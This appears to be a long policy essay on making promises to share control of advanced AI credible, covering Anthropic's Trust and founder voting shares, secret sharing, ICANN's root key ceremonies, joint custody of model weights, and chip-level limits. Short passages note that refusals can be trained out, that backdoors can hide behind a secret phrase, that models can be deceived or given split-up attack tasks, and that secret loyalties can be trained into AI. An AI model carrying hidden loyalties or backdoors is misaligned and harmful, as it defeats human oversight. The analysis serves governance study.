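The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which means that its trustees serve a stated aim rather than particular people. That aim matches Anthropic's own, which is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In an ordinary trust, the people it benefits can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can enforce this Trust's terms, but they mention no such right for the public. All three were outside lawyers for Anthropic and helped design the arrangement.

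According to Anthropic's 2023 announcement, the Trust has five seats for trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. One was Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's Foundation. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although under the 2023 design they had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive first.

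The Trust's power comes from Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The trustees also have a right to early warning of certain major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. They can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, but the company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidentiality or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

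Anthropic states in its stock market filing that the trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the Trust as able to stop company decisions. To stop the release of a dangerous model, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with people who would order management to wait.

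### A right the trustees were slow to use

The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and was later to elect two and then three. The charter, as quoted in the blog post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* and its comments, set the last step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, so the Trust gained the right to a second director in July 2024 and a third that November. This trigger was much firmer than OpenAI's promise to help a rival that came close to AGI. The board judged when fundraising had reached the target, but it had no discretion over the 2027 date.

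The trustees used their new rights late. They were due to elect their first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps until May 2024. The directors they chose did not become a majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the seven-member board. The Trust had been entitled to a majority for 17 months.

Kreps resigned the following month. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that his seat was still empty on 7 October. The board then had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other shareholders, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. So for more than four months, one of the founders held the deciding vote even though the Trust had a legal right to a majority of the board.

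### What the founders received

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve a new voting structure. The company then priced its shares on 18 November, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026).

The new structure includes a single Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by seven co-founders: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, but no claim on profits. Class A stock, the kind sold to the public, carries the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which has the same financial rights as Class A but normally no vote.

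Issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. But a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over Class F, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Giving away their shares would weaken the founders' interest in profit, but it would also reduce what they could lose from a bad decision.

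The founders decide by majority how to use the share. If most of them cannot agree, its votes follow the split among Class A votes, so a deadlock leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders. The founders still have some influence because they each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company's stock.

Class F ends once the number of founders still at the company, out of the original seven, has been below three for 90 days. Until then, the share keeps its full voting power as founders leave. If only three remained, any two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes.

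According to Dina (2026), *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, the founders may also name confidential, ranked successors. Lichtenberg describes the trigger as counting only the original seven. If successors also counted, the founders could postpone the trigger for decades by naming them, and outsiders would not know who the successors were.

### Who elects the board before and after the trigger

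Suppose Class A shareholders vote 80% to 20% for rival candidates to replace the three directors the Trust does not choose. If the founders agree among themselves, their candidates get all of Class F's 50.1% of the vote and a fifth of Class A's 49.9%, and win with about 60%. If the founders are deadlocked, Class F's votes split in the same proportion as Class A's, and the rivals win with 80%.

Suppose founders leave one by one, and on 1 March 2030 their number falls to two. If nobody rejoins, Class F ends on 30 May, and the rivals can win the next election even if the last two founders oppose them.

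| Situation | Four of the seven seats | Other three seats |
|---|---|---|
| At least three founders remain and most of them agree | The Trust | The founders |
| At least three founders remain but they are deadlocked | The Trust | Class A shareholders |
| Fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days | The Trust | Class A shareholders |

The Trust has a right to four seats, but filling one of them requires an additional approval (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

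Staggered elections would also slow new owners down. After Class F ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. If each group contained one of the three seats, an investor who bought most of the Class A stock would need three annual elections to win them all, and would still face the Trust's four directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

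The trigger therefore passes the founders' extra votes to investors. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the founders describe the change this way in a letter published with the prospectus. People who use Claude or are affected by it gain nothing from the change unless they buy shares.

### Who can overrule the Trust

An override is a rule that lets some group cancel the recipients' power. Anthropic announced one along with the Trust. It described the Trust as an experiment and wanted a "failsafe" in case the design proved wrong. A large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would grow as the Trust gained power. The rules have changed since then:

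| Date | Who could change the Trust's powers without its consent | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A supermajority of stockholders, growing over time | Morley and colleagues |
| 2024 charter, until November 2025 | Holders of 75% of the votes, or separate majorities of the founders' shares, the Series A shares and the other voting preferred shares | *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* |
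| 2024 charter, from November 2025 | Holders of 85% of the votes, or 75% of the founders' shares, half of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares | *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* |
| Charter in force on 7 October 2026 | Nobody, unless the unpublished trust agreement allowed it | loops |
| Filing of 26 October 2026, for the listing | The founders and employees together | Mowshowitz |

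Anthropic sold its Series A shares to its first large group of investors in 2021. Preferred shares are the kind investors in private companies usually buy.

The 2024 charter was harder to amend than its percentages suggest, because 75% of the directors also had to agree, which meant four on a board of five. Once the Trust had elected three directors, at least two of those three would have had to vote to weaken the Trust. But the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published, might have contained an easier way to weaken it.

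Stock without votes did not count towards the 85%. According to a comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Brian Israel, a lawyer for Anthropic, said that this non-voting stock included the Series B stock, much of which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought. If 30% of a company's stock has no vote, holders of about 60% of all its stock can have 85% of the votes, so a fairly small group of insiders can reach a threshold that looks very high.

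By October 2026, the charter no longer gave other shareholders a way to override the Trust. Converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. In their post, loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement.

The listing introduced Class E stock, which Anthropic gives to employees other than the co-founders. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, says Class E has no financial rights and a vote only on "certain limited matters." *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed on 2 November, uses the same words.

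After a close reading of the first filing, Mowshowitz concluded in a piece published on 28 October that the founders can, among other things, overrule the Trust with the employees' support. That fits the limited role described on the cover, and it makes Class E far more important than a tie-breaker. This reading is the best guide to the present rule, but Mowshowitz's summary does not give the share of employees who must agree. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic has kept its 2023 promise to make the override harder to use as the stakes rise.

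### Whether the override protects or weakens the Trust

In June 2026, before the listing, Fortune (2026) reported that Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic a better model than OpenAI because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust. Their study of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had convinced them that guardians who answer to nobody can ruin both a company and its mission. Trustees who know they can lose their powers have a reason to act carefully and explain themselves. If the required majority is large, investors cannot use this power to settle every disagreement.

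Critics, however, see the same rule as a sign that the Trust may be powerless. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked, yet it cited the Trust as a reason to believe it would put safety before profit. An override can also weaken trustees even if stockholders never vote to use it, because trustees may avoid any decision that would provoke such a vote.

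How much independence the trustees lose depends on who votes. Under the 85% rule, anyone with slightly more than 15% of the votes could have blocked that route. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders now need their employees' support instead. About nine in ten OpenAI employees sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023. If Anthropic's employees supported their founders as strongly, even an 85% threshold among them would not protect the Trust.

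The employees also own ordinary shares, so they would lose money if the trustees reduced the company's value. Management hires and dismisses staff, so it has some influence over who can vote. But founders who failed to persuade their own staff would have to accept the Trust's decision, which is a stronger check than a rule that let them act alone. Employees who thought a model was dangerous might well side with the trustees.

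Fried and Reiter valued the override because it made the Trust accountable to investors. On Mowshowitz's reading, the listing undermines that case, because the new version would make the Trust answer to the founders and staff whose work its directors supervise. A council can depose the ruler in Myerson's model, whereas Anthropic's founders could abolish the Trust with the help of their staff. Critics who feared that investors would silence the Trust have less to worry about, since Class A shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but more reason to worry about insiders.

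### Five trustees who choose their successors

By late October 2026, only one of the five trustees Anthropic originally chose was still on the Trust. This was its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees at that point were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than one for AI safety.

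Zinner reports that under the final prospectus, existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote and can renew their own terms without limit. They must give advance notice to the nominating committee of Anthropic's board, which includes Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president. This gives a founder the chance to object before the trustees decide, but not a veto.

Vonk counts seven founders and five trustees as the people in charge, and together they can elect the whole board. Twelve people in two groups are harder to capture than one chief executive. Under Delaware law, a merger or charter change generally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, so the Trust's directors and the founders can each block either.

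But nobody outside Anthropic and the Trust elected any of the twelve. The trustees also control every later appointment to the Trust, and three of them can outvote the other two. If they chose badly for several years, an ordinary Claude user could not vote them out or nominate anyone better. The founders and employees, or large stockholders willing to go to court, would have to correct the mistake.

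## Keys split among several holders

Anthropic's charter divides power between its founders and its trustees, and a court would have to enforce that division if one side ignored it. Cryptography can divide power without a court. For example, a company can split the password to a safe among seven people so that any five can open it together, while any four learn nothing about the password.

### How to split a secret

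Suppose eleven scientists want to lock up their papers so that the cabinet opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) replaces the locks with simple algebra.

Two points fix a straight line, but one point does not. In the simplest version of the method, the secret is the height of a line at x = 0. A dealer, the person who splits the secret, picks a random slope and gives each holder one other point on the line. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again, so 13 becomes 2. If the secret is 7 and the slope is 3, the line is

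f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

Three holders receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5. The first two can recover the secret together. The slope of the line through their points is 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Subtracting the slope from f(1) gives the secret, f(0) = 10 − 3 = 7.

The first holder knows only the number 10. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the holder learns nothing about the secret. Real systems use far larger numbers. To require k holders instead of two, the dealer uses a curve with k − 1 random coefficients, which takes k points to determine.

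Raising k, the number of holders needed to use the secret, lowers the risk that dishonest holders misuse it but raises the risk that too few holders can be reached. Suppose each of seven holders has a 10% chance of being dishonest and a 10% chance of being out of reach when needed. If k is three, the chance that at least three are dishonest is about 2.6%, and the chance that too few can be reached is about 0.02%. If k is five, the chance that at least five are dishonest is about 0.02%, and the chance that too few can be reached is about 2.6%. These odds assume that the holders are independent, which is often false when one company employs several of them.

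Some holders can also have more shares than others. In Shamir's example, any three executives of a company can sign a cheque together, but the president, who holds three shares, can sign alone. A controller that hands out shares but keeps enough to act alone has not given up any power.

Another weakness is that the dealer knows the whole secret. In Shamir's example, a machine also assembles a temporary copy of the signing key for each signature and then destroys it, so whoever controls the machine might keep a copy. Newer methods let the holders create a key jointly and sign with it without assembling it, but they cannot erase a copy that somebody made before the key was split.

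### The ceremony for the internet's root key

ICANN, which took over the internet's naming system from the US government in 2016, manages the best-known divided key, called the root key. The root key is at the top of a chain of digital signatures that computers use to check that an answer about a domain name is genuine. Every three months it signs the working keys, which sign the root zone file.

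ICANN keeps the key at two guarded sites, in Los Angeles and in Culpeper, Virginia, inside devices that erase it if anyone tampers with them. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of the seven "crypto officers" assigned to a site must take part before a device will work. Another seven people hold shares of a second key, which protects the backups, and five of them can recover that key. Requiring more people makes sense for an emergency power that ICANN hopes never to use, but it would make routine work more likely to fail for lack of people.

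These 21 people are called trusted community representatives. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists holders from 17 countries, only three of whom are American, and bars anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate PTI or Verisign. The representatives cannot act without the staff who open the doors and safes. ICANN's *The Key to the Internet and Key Ceremonies* (2023) says a dozen or more people are needed, and rejects the popular story that seven people control the internet.

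Anyone can watch the key being used. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the live broadcast of the 12 November 2026 ceremony, footage from three audit cameras, the script with the participants' notes, and the computer logs. IANA (2026) reported that auditors found no exceptions in the handling of the key for the sixteenth year in a row.

The policy allows the key to sign only the root zone's own set of keys. The key cannot be used to add or delete a domain, read anyone's messages or switch off the internet. Someone who stole the key and intercepted traffic could use it to make false DNS answers look genuine.

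The representatives have less power than the thresholds suggest. One of them explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that they never handle the signing key, because ICANN's staff do the signing. A crypto officer takes home a metal key that opens a safe deposit box at ICANN's site. The box holds a smart card, and every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which the policy publishes.

If the officers cannot come, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) tells staff to drill the boxes open and film themselves doing it. The recovery shares also depend on ICANN. *Secret Sharing*, a textbook chapter, quotes an ICANN manager who said that five holders could decrypt the key after disasters on both American coasts. But they would also need an encrypted backup, and current policy keeps the backups at the same two sites.

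This emergency procedure is needed because signatures expire, and without fresh ones, computers that check them would start rejecting genuine answers. A real veto would therefore let a few absent officers break the naming system for much of the world. The representatives can delay the staff and expose misconduct, but they cannot stop ICANN if it is willing to break its rules in public.

Both sites are also under one government. The representative writing for APNIC worries that the United States could keep foreign colleagues out and raises the idea of a site near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires PTI to keep its primary operations in the United States and calls for at least two sites there.

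### The key change of October 2026

On 11 October 2026, ICANN replaced the root key for only the second time since 2010. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, staff generated the new key in April 2024 and added it to the root zone in January 2025. They plan to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it on 22 March.

The long wait gave other people's computers time to accept the change. Many trust a new root key only after it has appeared for 30 days signed by the old key, as APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains. By July, more than 95% of the systems that report their status had accepted the new key, according to ICANN. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says ICANN declared the change complete on 15 October and was investigating reports of some affected systems. At the November ceremony, staff prepared signatures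 for the next stage and others in case they had to back out.

These computers limit ICANN more firmly than the officers do. If staff made a replacement key without using the old one, the new key would lack that month-long introduction, and the operators of those computers would have to choose to install it.

Splitting a private key does not help if someone can work it out from the public key. IANA's disaster plan covers that possibility, but the 2026 change replaced the key with another of the same type, so the risk stayed much the same.

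### Signatures, delays and councils on blockchains

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in sync. Programs on it can hold money and run on published code, but somebody can usually change that code. Many projects therefore require several people to sign a change. Each signer has a complete key, and the ledger counts the signatures, so nobody has to combine pieces of a secret key, and everyone can see which keys approved the change.

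A second safeguard is to announce an approved change some days before it takes effect, so that users who dislike it can withdraw their money first. But the delay also applies to fixes, which gives a thief who has found a flaw time to exploit it, so some projects have a security council that can act at once. Holders of the token of Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, elect a council of twelve, any nine of whom can make an emergency change without delay. Users can therefore be sure of time to leave before a bad change only if at least four of the twelve refuse to misuse that power.

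Two large thefts show how splitting keys can fail even when the mathematics works. In March 2022, thieves took about $620 million from Ronin, a network for an online game, by obtaining five of nine keys. The game's developer held four of them and still had a temporary permission to use a fifth, so the thieves mostly needed to break into one company. In February 2025, hackers altered the web page where managers at the exchange Bybit approved transfers. The managers signed what looked like a routine payment and lost about $1.5 billion. Like the town council that approved the engineers' plan, they could not check what they were approving.

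Users of a blockchain can also fork it, copying everyone's balances along with the code. The company behind the Steem blockchain owned a large stake in it and had said it would not vote with that stake. The entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company in February 2020. The network's operators froze the stake, and Sun had them voted out with the help of exchanges that voted with their customers' coins. In March, the losing side started a copy of the ledger, called Hive, without the company's coins. An ordinary open-source fork takes away the controller's users, but this one also removed the controller's holdings from the new ledger.

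That punishment works only for things that exist on the ledger. Nobody can fork dollars in a bank.

### Libra's promise to open its network

In June 2019, Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that would be backed by a reserve of bank deposits and government bonds. An association, initially of 28 companies and nonprofits, would run the computers that confirmed payments. The association promised to begin moving, within five years of the launch, to an open network that any operator could join if it met the technical requirements.

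The promise was weak because the association would decide when to launch and had promised only to begin the change within five years. The association also admitted in its white paper that nobody had yet proved that an open network could safely handle payments for billions of people. The future operators had no organisation and no contract, so nobody could hold the association to its word.

Governments objected to the whole project, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal left within months. Because regulators feared that unknown operators might take control of the system, the association's revised plan of April 2020 replaced the open network with a more open way of admitting members. The currency never launched, and the association, by then renamed Diem, sold its assets in early 2022.

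Facebook and its partners may have meant what they said in 2019, but they needed regulators' permission more than the trust of operators who did not yet exist. Former staff later built new blockchains with the project's published code, which nobody could withdraw.

A plan to hand a powerful AI model to whoever qualifies would probably meet the same objection, because governments will want to know who holds it.

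### Joint custody of model weights

Patell and Guest distinguish costly signals, which work through the costs a country bears or risks, from what they call foreclosure guarantees, which make a harmful action very difficult or impossible. Joint custody of a model's weights is meant to be a foreclosure guarantee. A company would encrypt the weights and split the key among itself, a regulator and several governments, so that nobody could run the model alone.

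Parts of this already exist. Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to the weights of its most capable model. That guards against one rogue employee, but both people answer to the same management. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can keep weights encrypted until they reach protected hardware, and can produce a signed report on the hardware and software in use. Splitting the key between a developer and outsiders is still a proposal.

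The greatest weakness of splitting keys among several holders is that earlier copies of the model may survive. A developer saves a model many times during training, loads it onto thousands of chips and keeps backups. If one unencrypted copy survives, its owner can run the model without asking the other keyholders, who may never find out.

ICANN deals with this problem by recording who has held the root key since the day staff created it. If the record lapses while a copy is travelling between the sites, the policy treats the key as compromised and forbids its use. A company cannot start such a record after it has trained a model on its own computers. The other holders would have to watch the training from the start, at a site they control jointly. Even then, the developer's staff would know how to train another model, just as American scientists in 1946 would still have known how to build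 an atomic bomb.

The other difficulty is that the chips must decrypt a model to run it in the normal way. Staff use the root key for one afternoon every three months, in front of witnesses, but a popular AI model answers requests every second on thousands of machines, so the keyholders cannot approve each use. They can only release the model's key to certain machines for a certain time and then trust whoever runs those machines.

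Protected hardware reduces the need for that trust but does not remove it. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail that extracted secrets from protected Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. They could also undermine the signed reports used to verify Nvidia's protected chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a data centre's owner has.

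Mathematical methods can run a model while its weights stay divided or encrypted throughout. In 2023, a system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) from a small language model. Later methods are faster, but they still take far more computation than running a model normally. Alternatively, each holder can run some of the model's layers on its own machines, so that any holder can stop the model by switching its machines off. This slows the model, and it too fails if the developer kept a full copy.

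### Chips that enforce agreed limits

Governments could also build the limit into the hardware. Patell and Guest list measures that the United States could start to implement, including hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities.

Nvidia tried a simpler limit in 2021 with a graphics card designed to slow down when used to mine cryptocurrency. Within weeks, the company accidentally released software that removed the limit on some machines, and by 2022 miners had programs that bypassed it completely. A government that wanted to escape a limit on military AI could spend far more than the people who broke this one to earn a little more from a gaming card.

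The tools available for AI chips mostly concern location. In 2025, Nvidia developed optional software that can estimate a chip's location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that May, would require location checks on exported chips.

More ambitious designs are still proposals. One would make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new digital licence, and several governments could each hold part of the key that signs the licences. Another, known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would seal a secure processor in with each AI chip to check that the chip's work followed agreed rules. Changing those rules would require signatures from the parties to the agreement.

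Such limits would not reach the millions of chips already in use without them. Owners could also open and alter new chips, so inspectors would have to visit. A chip can count calculations and perhaps distinguish training from ordinary use, but it cannot easily detect whether a model is designing a medicine or a weapon. A cap on computing power would also become less effective as developers learned to train equally capable models with less of it.

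The maker's own signing key is another weak point. If one company in one country can issue new software for every chip, it can remove the limit for its friends or shut down its rivals' chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Splitting the licensing key among governments would not reassure Beijing unless they also split the power to change the software that checks the licence.

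### Models that refuse to break a treaty

A model could itself act as a check by refusing unlawful orders, as an official or soldier might once have done. In 2025, Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi proposed "treaty-following AI", AI agents that obey the state they work for except where an order would breach a particular treaty.

Developers already train models to follow written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec includes rules that neither users nor companies building on OpenAI's models can override. Anthropic goes further by instructing Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But Anthropic also instructs Claude not to resist the company's legitimate efforts to correct or retrain it, and the company can rewrite these rules. Using such training to bind a government to a treaty is still only an idea.

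A controller that holds the weights can cheaply train out a model's refusals, as researchers did with Llama 2, or quietly use a different model. A developer could also hide an exception that only a secret phrase activates, and inspectors have no reliable way to find it.

Deception would work without any retraining. Suppose two countries promise not to attack each other's power grids, which run on the same control software. An officer asks the model to find flaws in that software so that engineers can protect the country's own plants. The request is lawful if the officer is telling the truth, and the model has no way to check. The officer could also divide an attack into small tasks and give each to a separate copy of the model. If the model refuses too readily, it becomes useless for real defence, and the government will look for another one.

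The two sides would also have to agree on who interprets the treaty. If each trains its own model on its own reading, each model may approve acts that the other side regards as a breach. A joint panel could settle disputed cases, but it would be too slow for decisions that a model makes in seconds.

Each of these devices could cover a gap in another. Joint custody would stop one government from retraining the model, and a chip could report which model it was running. But a government that could open the chips without anyone noticing might defeat both. Patell and Guest think that if the United States were certain to gain overwhelming power alone, it would struggle to make a promise of restraint credible, though technical breakthroughs combined with a large policy effort might achieve it. They are more hopeful about rivals who doubt that such power is possible or that the United States would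 use it against them, because making those rivals modestly more confident might prevent a war.

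## How advanced AI weakens the usual guarantees

Many of the guarantees in earlier handovers held because somebody could still hurt the controller after it broke its word. Parliament could depose a king, and the other banks could abandon Bank of America's card. The case that advanced AI weakens such guarantees has four premises:

- control becomes worth far more;
- the controller needs fewer people;
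- events move faster than institutions;
- a controller can secretly keep what it claims to have given away.

People dispute all four, but a promise can fail even if only one of them is true. In the earlier model, a promise holds when the controller's expected loss from breaking it is greater than the gain. The expected loss is p, the chance of punishment, times C, what the controller loses if punished. The gain depends on V, the yearly value of control.

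### A larger prize

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes an extreme rise in V. If AI speeds up AI research enough, the first project to build AGI might soon have superintelligence. It could then automate more than 99% of the economy, build its own army, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. Researchers call a lead this large a decisive strategic advantage. The project might still give power back to others, but nobody could force it to.

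Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt this picture. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that a state could escape nuclear retaliation in three ways. It could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation. Submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater, and a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. According to a summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, Russia or China could still do vast damage to the United States with 5% of its arsenal. The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), adding that an attacker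 could not test its plan under real conditions beforehand.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* replies that, by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about 90%. The leading country could then quickly build what it needed to attack a rival's nuclear forces, while the rival struggled to build countermeasures. Lalwani also accepts that very fast progress could change the calculation. Much therefore depends on the size of the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that an AI system that would overwhelm a country using today's AI might give no such advantage over a rival only slightly behind. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise argues that what matters is the gap in capabilities, not being first by a week.

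The sceptics have good reasons to doubt world domination, but V could outgrow a fixed penalty long before that. A company could reach that point by taking over a large share of the world's office work, without threatening any country's nuclear missiles. Nuclear deterrence also protects only countries that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them. It doesn't protect a company's customers, or citizens whose own government reneges.

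A larger prize could also make sharing easier. A controller who keeps a fifth of an enormous fortune may already have everything they want, so the rest might be worth little to them. This would help if the controller mainly wants to be rich, but less if they want to win or fear what rivals would do with their share.

### Fewer people who can refuse

A controller that breaks its word has usually needed help from soldiers, officials or engineers. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They describe three dangers. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. A developer could train a secret loyalty into systems that an army later buys, and those systems could pass it on to successors they help build. Or a few people could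 keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to out-plan and out-hack everyone else.

If AI replaces the staff, p falls because fewer people are able to resist. C falls too, because a strike or a mass resignation does the controller little harm when machines do the work. In November 2023, about 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave, and their threat decided who ran the company. If AI had been doing most of their work, the threat would have been much weaker, and whoever controlled the computers would probably have won.

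But staff do not always restrain the right party. OpenAI's employees, for example, defeated the board. An AI workforce could even make a handover easier, because recipients could take over the workers along with the machines. The three towns in the desalination example would not have to rely on the company's engineers, as long as the AI had no hidden loyalty to the company.

The premise is also weaker while people still have to build chip factories, repair power lines and guard data centres, because they can refuse to work. But a controller needs to replace only the people whose refusal could stop it at the decisive moment, and they may be a small part of the workforce. The controller would also have to trust its AI completely, since a leader who gives an army to machines that don't reliably obey may lose power to them. That risk ought to deter a cautious leader, but a desperate one may accept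 it.

### Events that outrun institutions

The superpowers took decades to develop their procedures for managing nuclear risk, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that nothing equivalent exists yet for AI more advanced than people. Weapons are also slow to replace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of a new class of American missile submarine. Work on the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI greatly speeds up research, a rival could find a way to defeat these submarines before the navy could change them.

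Institutions that enforce promises can also be slow. ICANN's community needs about ten weeks to remove the board, and South Africa's Constitutional Court took four months to rule on the first draft of the constitution. A controller that grows much stronger in that time may be able to ignore the result. The punishment comes too late, as it did in Myerson's weak court, and p falls even though everyone follows the rules.

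Patell and Guest found a similar weakness in proposals to give Congress more say over war. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours, so the president might not have to consult Congress.

Nobody knows how fast events will move. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and that this could sometimes be unworkable. *Against racing to AGI* cites historical work by Ding and Dafoe, who think it unlikely that a country could quickly turn an advance in AI into military dominance. Recipients can also agree on triggers in advance, so that they do not have to debate what to do during a crisis.

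Experts disagree about whether fast AI development is bad. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that a long period of uncertainty about rivals' progress is more dangerous than a fast, open race. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Slower development is usually better for a promise to share power, because recipients have more time to respond as the controller gains strength.

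### Copies that survive the handover

Removal was the most robust punishment in the earlier model, but a hidden copy of an AI system would weaken it. In that model's example, a 40% chance of removal was enough to deter a controller from reneging if sharing left it with 60% of V. If a secret copy would let the controller keep half of V after removal, the chance of removal has to be at least 80%. If the copy preserved more than 60% of V, the controller would gain by reneging even if it was certain to be removed.

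Secrecy also lowers p, because nobody can punish a breach they haven't noticed. According to Patell and Guest, inspectors must confirm both that the AI systems they know about behave as promised and that no others exist. To rule out secret data centres, they might have to track large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military AI are often identical in function, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets.

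A hidden copy of an AI model is of little use without many chips to run it on. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to disguise, so a secret copy is most dangerous if the controller also has secret computers, or if better methods let the copy do a lot with few chips. The copy also becomes less useful as newer models overtake it, so it matters more in the first months after a handover than five years later.

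### Promising not to use dominance

*Demonstrating Restraint* is about how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them as independent states, which Patell and Guest call trampling. A rival that expected to be trampled might attack before the United States gained the power to do it, even at the risk of nuclear war. This problem exists even though companies build the AI, because rivals may see little difference between a company and its government. For example, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the abilities that Google DeepMind showed with its Go-playing program, AlphaGo, to American state power.

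Restraint differs from a handover because a restrained United States would keep its AI and every decision about it, and would promise only not to use it in one particular way. But it would still face the same difficulty as a controller that promises to share power, because others must judge today what it will do when it is much stronger.

Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost that a government could accept to show that it means what it says:

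| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost by keeping its word? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Money spent on research into making AI follow rules |
| Instalment | Later | No | Funding that research every year |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | Loss of reputation after breaking a public promise |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | A deposit that it gets back |

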